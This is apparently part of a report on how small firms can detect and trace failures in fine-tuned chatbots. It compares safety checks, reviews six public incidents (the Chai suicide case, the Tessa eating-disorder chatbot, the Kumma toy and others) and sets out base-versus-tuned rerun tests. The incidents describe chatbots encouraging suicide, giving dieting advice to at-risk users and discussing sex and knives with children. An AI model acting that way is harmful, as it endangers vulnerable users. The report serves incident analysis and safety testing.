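The checks also differ in which of the three kinds of harm they would reveal.

| Check | Helping with harmful requests | Harmful behaviour nobody asked for | Confident errors about medicines |
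|---|---|---|---|
| Public safety test, before and after | Catches large increases | Catches it only if the test covers ordinary questions too | Misses them |
| Same test during training | Catches large increases and shows when they began | Same | Misses them |
| Own medicine questions, put to both models | Misses it | Catches it only by chance | Catches common errors on the subjects tested |
| Another model reading live conversations | Catches most cases | Catches most cases | Catches some, if it has the correct information |

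The cheapest checks are therefore the least useful for detecting the failure that the advice service is most likely to have. SORRY-Bench includes requests for medical advice, but it counts a substantial answer as a failure and a refusal as a success. The service trained its chatbot to answer such questions, so the chatbot's score in that category would get worse even if every dose it gave were correct.

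Live review can catch confident errors if the service gives the reviewing model its leaflets and past instructions. The reviewer could then check each dose against the relevant leaflet and alert an employee if they differ. If the reviewer runs on another company's servers, the service has to send that company its patients' conversations. The service could run an open-weight reviewer on its own machine instead, but a small one might make some of the same mistakes as the chatbot.

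Pressure to release quickly and the difficulty of writing good tests may keep small firms from doing this more than a lack of money does. Among the small companies in Gradient Flow's survey, 54% named pressure to release products quickly as an obstacle to governing their AI, and 40% named a lack of budget. In Inngest's survey, the most common complaint about testing tools, at 31%, was that it is hard to write tests that catch important failures. For the advice service, writing those tests requires knowledge of medicines more than knowledge of AI, and it could hire a pharmacist for a few days even if it employs no testers.

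## Who noticed first in documented cases, and whether the cause was traced

Six public cases from 2023 to 2026 suggest what happens when nobody catches a failure before release. Only one company, the maker of the Chai chatbot, said it had fine-tuned a model. The other five cases involved a charity's chatbot and several talking toys, and the published reports about them don't mention fine-tuning. The reports also don't say whether the companies employed anyone to test AI models, so some may not be small firms in the strict sense. Most of the cases are hazards, because reporters or researchers found the fault while testing.

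### Chai: a fine-tuned model and a death

In 2023 Belgian newspapers reported that a young father had killed himself after six weeks of conversations with Eliza, a chatbot on the app Chai. His widow gave the chat logs to the newspaper La Libre. According to Vice's *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023), the chatbot had encouraged him to kill himself and told him that his wife and children were dead. His widow believes he would be alive without the chatbot. He also had a history of psychological difficulties, so nobody can say how much the chatbot contributed.

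Chai Research, the company behind the app, had built its chatbot on GPT-J, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes how the company fine-tuned GPT-J on novels and other literature because ordinary conversation data had made it bland. A second model, called a reward model, scored several possible replies to each message for how engaging they were, and the chatbot sent the highest-scoring one.

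Chai tested new reward models on live users. If a model led to longer conversations than the previous best, the company ran another test with two groups of at least 10,000 new users to see whether more of them came back. Few small firms could monitor a product on that scale. But Chai was measuring engagement, so six weeks of intense conversation would have counted as a success.

EleutherAI had no usage data from Chai's copy of its model, and there is no report that it knew of the problem before the public. Chai's co-founder William Beauchamp said the company began working around the clock on a fix as soon as it heard about the death. The app began showing a help message under risky conversations, but Vice's reporters could still get harmful information about suicide by asking. Belgium's state secretary for digitalisation called the death "a serious precedent", according to a press report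 in the AI Incident Database.

The other co-founder, Thomas Rianlan, said it would be wrong to blame EleutherAI's model, because "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was Chai's work. No company in the other five cases came as close to naming a cause. But this was Rianlan's opinion, not a test result. EleutherAI had released GPT-J without safety training, so the model had no refusals for Chai's tuning to remove, and it might have encouraged the man even without that tuning.

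Reporters at another newspaper, De Standaard, created a different character on the app, posed as a depressed person and received similar encouragement, according to *Chatbot convinces Belgian to commit suicide*, a forum post that relays their article. The fault therefore didn't depend on Eliza's particular instructions, but the test could not show whether it came from GPT-J, the fine-tuning or the reward model.

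### Tessa: a new feature, with no fine-tuning reported

Tessa was a chatbot that the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, offered to people at risk of eating disorders. The researchers who designed it had written all its answers in advance, and a company called Cass ran it for NEDA free of charge. In 2022 Cass added a feature that let Tessa generate new answers, according to WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023).

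In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating-disorder charity, complained that Tessa had told her to avoid "unhealthy" snacks. NEDA passed on her screenshots, and the wording soon disappeared. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, says NEDA reported another bad answer in early 2023, which Cass also fixed. In late May Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder, tried Tessa and posted on social media about the advice it gave her on cutting calories and losing weight. *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice* (2023) reports that NEDA at first dismissed the criticism. NEDA took Tessa down less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent screenshots.

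The people involved still disagreed about the cause. Rauws said the answer about snacks came from Tessa's prewritten script, but a leader of the original research team denied having written it. Rauws also said NEDA's contract covered the new feature, while NEDA said Cass had never told it about the change. Press coverage was confused too, and one article listed in AI Incident Database's *Chatbot Tessa gives unauthorized diet advice to users seeking help* said Tessa had not been built with generative AI. None of these accounts names the model behind the new feature, so we cannot tell whether its provider knew.

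### Kumma: a toy on a provider's platform

In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published tests of AI toys in *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). The report found that a $99 teddy bear called Kumma would say where to find knives, pills and matches. In longer conversations it discussed sex in explicit detail and raised new sexual topics itself. Its maker, FoloToy of Singapore, ran it on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default and let customers choose other models. There is no report that FoloToy had fine-tuned any of them.

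The report came out on 13 November. The next day PIRG said OpenAI had suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies, according to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025). FoloToy said it would withdraw Kumma for a safety audit, according to The New York Times' *FoloToy AI toy bear ‘Kumma’ speaks of sex, knives and pills*. Kumma was back on sale before the end of the month, and its settings page offered OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 models, according to the technology site Futurism.

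OpenAI should have been able to detect Kumma's failures easily, because the conversations ran through its model and it had told PIRG that it monitors its services for violations. The public accounts describe no action by OpenAI before PIRG's tests. This is weaker evidence against provider monitoring than it seems, because children are unlikely to raise the subjects that PIRG's researchers did, so the researchers' conversations may have been the only ones of that kind.

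OpenAI also had little information about what its customers were building. In 2026 PIRG signed up as a developer with five providers, and Futurism reports that only Anthropic asked what the product was for and whether children would use it. PIRG then built a simulated AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each.

### More toys in 2026

In November 2026 a BBC reporter tested a £75 plush toy called Doubao, sold in Britain as My Baby Bunny for children as young as three. *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that she asked it what "sexual" meant. The toy seems to have misheard her, because it replied as if she had threatened to hurt herself and told her to call the emergency services. The BBC couldn't find out who made the toy, even after asking the shop, industry insiders and possible manufacturers, so it had nobody to ask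 for an explanation.

The same month, NBC News found that a plush cat called Contixo AI Pixie-Paw described massacres and sexual violence to testers. Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to stop selling it online after NBC contacted them, according to *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves* (Tangermann, 2026).

PIRG also tested seven more toys that year. Two of them, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, gave sexually explicit answers and said where to find dangerous objects. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that their filters became less reliable as conversations went on.

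On 23 November more than 150 organisations and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling such toys. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that by 3 December Amazon had removed products from eight brands, including Contixo, GoLabs and Alilo, and said that sellers of AI toys needed its approval. KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that California will soon ban sales of these toys for four years. These measures protect children even if nobody finds the cause, but they also give the makers less reason to look for it.

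### The cases compared

| Case | What the company had changed | Fine-tuning? | Who noticed first | How long it took | Did the provider know before the public? | Cause traced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chai | The model's weights and how the app chose replies | Yes | The user's widow | Six weeks of conversations, ending in a death | No sign that it did | The company blamed its own work, without publishing a test |
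| Tessa | Added generated answers to a scripted chatbot | None reported | The head of another charity | Seven months from first complaint to shutdown | Provider not named | No; those involved disagree |
| Kumma | Put GPT-4o in a toy | None reported | A consumer group | OpenAI acted within about a day of the report | No sign that it did | No |
| My Baby Bunny | Unknown | Unknown | A BBC reporter | Unknown | Provider not named | No, though the toy probably misheard |
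| AI Pixie-Paw | Unknown | Unknown | NBC News | Three retailers acted once NBC contacted them | Provider not named | No |
| AI Panda and Smart AI Bunny | Unknown | Unknown | A consumer group | Amazon had removed them by 3 December | Provider not named | No |

As far as the reports show, someone outside the companies noticed first in all six cases. But a firm that catches its own mistake has little reason to announce it, so such cases rarely become public, and these six don't show that outsiders find most failures. If Maxwell hadn't posted about Tessa, hardly anyone would have heard of the two earlier complaints, which NEDA and Cass had dealt with privately.

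None of the cases closely resembles the advice service's problem. Chai is the only confirmed case of fine-tuning, and it deliberately made its chatbot more emotional, whereas the advice service trained on ordinary records and got an unwanted side effect.

### Rerunning the conversation on both models

To find out whether fine-tuning caused a failure, an engineer can replay the conversation on the base model and the tuned model. At the advice service, this would take four steps:

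1. Recover the conversation up to the bad answer, along with the standing instructions, any documents the software added, the settings and the exact version of each model.
2. Have each model write the next answer 100 times, with everything else the same.
3. Shuffle the 200 answers and give them to a pharmacist, who marks each one without knowing which model wrote it.
4. Compare the two failure rates.

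The repeats matter because the answers vary, as PIRG's researchers found with the toys. If the tuned model fails at a rate p₁ and the base model at a rate p₂ in n runs each, the standard error of the difference is

√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

Chance alone rarely produces a difference of more than two standard errors. If the tuned model recommends a double dose in 30 of 100 runs and the base model does so in two, the difference is 28 percentage points with a standard error of about five, so the fine-tuning almost certainly made the advice worse. If the tuned model fails three times and the base model once, the difference could easily be due to chance. If the true failure rates were 3% and 1%, the service would need about 770 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and the pharmacist would need about 26 hours to mark them at a minute per answer.

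The service will often need far fewer runs than that. A fault that appears in one conversation in 2,000 may appear in a third of the reruns, because each rerun starts from a question that has already triggered it.

If the engineer replays a long conversation, such as a six-week chat, up to its last message, the base model receives thousands of lines that the tuned model wrote, presented as its own, and it may continue in the same style. A fairer test would also start both models from the beginning, with a script or another model playing the user, so that each writes its own replies. This applies to Chai and also to Kumma, whose worst answers came in conversations of up to an hour.

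The comparison has four possible results. Whichever one it gives, the firm should first warn any patients who may have received the bad advice.

| Result | What it suggests | Who else should know |
|---|---|---|
| Both models fail | The base model has the fault, or the firm's instructions or documents cause it in both | The provider, if the base model also fails without the firm's additions; otherwise whoever maintains those additions |
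| Only the tuned model fails | Fine-tuning introduced the fault | The deployer, and the provider, which could warn other modifiers |
| Only the base model fails | Fine-tuning removed the fault, so the product may have been running the base model by mistake, or an older tuned version | Whoever runs the service, including any host; the provider, about the base model |
| Neither model fails | The fault is rare, or it lies outside both models | Whoever supplies the other parts of the product |

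If both models fail, the engineer should repeat the test without the firm's instructions and documents. Kumma is a rough parallel, because customers could change its model while the rest of the toy stayed the same. The bear said where to find matches when it ran on GPT-4o, and explained how to light one when it ran on a model from the French company Mistral. This is only a hint that the toy's own safeguards were weak whatever the model, because PIRG didn't publish a full comparison on identical questions.

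If only the tuned model fails, the service can find the examples responsible. It could remove the old answers about the vitamin from the training file, train a new copy with the same settings and random seed, and run the test again. If the double doses stop, those answers probably caused them. A few repeats would help rule out luck.

Even if only the base model fails, a patient did receive the bad answer. One possible explanation is that the firm keeps its fine-tuning in a separate adapter file and the server failed to load it.

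In the My Baby Bunny case, neither model may have failed. The fault was probably in the speech recognition, so an engineer who typed the reporter's question into the model might get a sensible answer every time. An engineer who resubmitted the misheard words would get the crisis message again, which would be the right answer to those words.

Even when neither model fails, the fault may still be there, because 100 runs without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 3%.

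### Missing logs, retired models and unknown ancestry

Nobody has published such a comparison for any of the six cases, and in most of them an outsider couldn't have made one.

A full log is usually the first thing missing. The public evidence about Chai came from the dead man's family, and the evidence about Tessa came from screenshots. Both show what the chatbot wrote but not its settings or instructions. Rauws wouldn't give details of the early-2023 complaint about Tessa because Cass's privacy policy required the user's permission. A log of which part of the software produced each answer could have settled the dispute over the snacks without revealing anything about the user.

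The base model may also have changed or disappeared. Once OpenAI shuts down GPT-4o in January 2027, PIRG won't be able to repeat its tests on the model that Kumma used. A provider can also update a model without changing its name, so testers would rerun their tests on a different model without knowing it. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model such as GPT-J can still run it, but outsiders lack Chai's tuned version and reward model, which only the company can supply.

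Often the public doesn't know which model a product uses. Murray and colleagues found that Curio, another toymaker, did not say which models its toys used and named OpenAI and Perplexity only in its fine print, as companies that might receive a child's data. They also couldn't determine which model the Miko 3 robot used. Mortimer (2026), in *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny*, counted at least 28 AI chatbot toys on sale in Britain with no evidence of safety testing. If many of them share one faulty base model, shoppers and regulators have no easy way to find out.

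Even reports that name the model can get it wrong. The Brussels Times' *Belgian man dies by suicide following exchanges with ChatGPT* (2023) names the wrong model in its headline, although the article names GPT-J. The summary in OECD's *Belgian Man Dies by Suicide After AI Chatbot Encourages Self-Sacrifice* (2023) also names GPT-J, but the explanation below refers to a "ChatGPT-based chatbot". A reader who wanted to alert the provider could have written to OpenAI, which was not involved.

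Chai's accounts of its training data are hard to reconcile. Beauchamp told Vice that the company had trained its AI on the "largest conversational dataset in the world", but the company wrote in its paper that it fine-tuned the chatbot on literature because conversation data worked less well. Beauchamp may have meant the data for the reward model, and anyone trying to trace the fault would need to know whether he did.

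### Research on model lineage

*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) represents a model's ancestry as a diagram in which each model or dataset is a point, with an arrow to anything made from it. If an arrow leads from A to B, A is B's parent. If a path of several arrows leads from A to B, A is B's ancestor. The advice service's chatbot has two parents, the base model and the file of old chats, and the base model's training data are a more distant ancestor.

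Tracing is hard because these ingredients don't stay separate. Hopkins and colleagues compare the result to a blended soup, unlike Lego bricks, which keep their shape when joined. Different combinations of base model and training could produce chatbots that behave identically, so you can't tell from behaviour alone which ingredient was at fault. The rerun partly solves this by removing the fine-tuning and leaving everything else unchanged.

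The same method works for longer chains. Suppose the advice service had started from somebody else's medical version of Llama. An engineer could test the conversation on the original Llama, the medical version and the service's version, and the fault probably entered at the first version that fails. If the medical version is no longer available, the engineer can only say that the fault entered in one of the last two steps.

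A firm may also not know how the models and datasets it uses are related. Hopkins and colleagues give the example of a dataset that went into the base model and also, unknown to the firm, into its fine-tuning data. The resulting model may be overconfident on that material, and the firm would have no reason to check.

Explanations can also degrade as they pass between companies. Hopkins and colleagues studied a hiring tool whose developer relies on other companies' models and has to use those companies' explanations to explain the tool's predictions. They showed, mathematically and in experiments, that the final explanation becomes less faithful as the chain gets longer or wider. They didn't study failure reports, but those may degrade in a similar way. After the double-dose case passes from the patient to a clinic, the service, a host and the provider, it may have become "inaccurate medical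 answer". Sending the original conversation with each report, with the patient's details removed, would prevent some of that loss.

An engineer can sometimes infer which parent an open-weight model was tuned from, because a tuned model's weights usually stay close to its parent's. Han and Takahashi used weight measurements to identify the likely parent of two models. This method doesn't work for a toy whose model runs on a company's private server, because outsiders can't inspect the weights.

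### Why so few cases are known

Williams and colleagues found verifiable examples of modifiers causing concrete harm "surprisingly scarce". They suggested this was because it is hard to prove that a modification caused a harm, and because journalists tend to cover AI misuse without asking whether anyone had modified the model. The scarcity could also mean that such harms are rare, or that nobody notices them.

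Han and Takahashi's audit gives some reason to think such harms are rare, but it hardly measured confident errors, which are the most likely failure at a firm like the advice service.

Confident errors are also the most likely to go unnoticed. Maxwell recognised Tessa's advice as harmful because she had lived with an eating disorder and worked in the field. She thought the same advice "might sound benign to the general listener". Few patients could draw on similar experience to recognise a wrong dose.

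The idea best supported by the six cases is that people notice failures but don't trace their causes. Four of the six have no publicly named base model, and in those nobody can rule out fine-tuning as the cause. But a failure has to be noticed to reach the news, so we would expect reported cases to be ones that people noticed. They don't show how many failures went unnoticed.

Researchers could separate the three explanations by studying a random sample of firms that had put tuned models into use.

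| What researchers would do | If harms are rare | If people don't notice them | If people notice but don't trace them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have experts grade a random sample of real answers | Few failures | Many failures, few of which led to complaints | Many failures, a fair share of which led to complaints |
| Read the firms' complaint records | Few relevant complaints | Few relevant complaints | Many, closed without a rerun |
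| Rerun the failures on the base and tuned models | Few cases where only the tuned model fails | Many such cases, new to the firm | Many such cases, already known to the firm |

Complaint records alone wouldn't be enough, because they look the same whether harms are rare or unnoticed. Combined with the expert review, though, they would allow an estimate of how many faults both had missed. Biologists use a similar method to count fish in a lake:

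total faults ≈ (faults in complaints × faults in review) / faults in both

Suppose patients complain about 10 faults, reviewers find 20, and 4 faults appear on both lists. The estimated total is 10 × 20 / 4 = 50. The two lists contain 26 different faults between them, so about 24 remain undiscovered. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a fault more likely to be on the other. Obvious faults will tend to appear on both, so the true total is probably higher.

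A study like this would need the cooperation of many firms. It would be easier to start by asking the companies in cases that are already public which base model and version they used and whether they had changed its weights. A company that had changed the weights and still has a record of the conversation could run the comparison in an afternoon.
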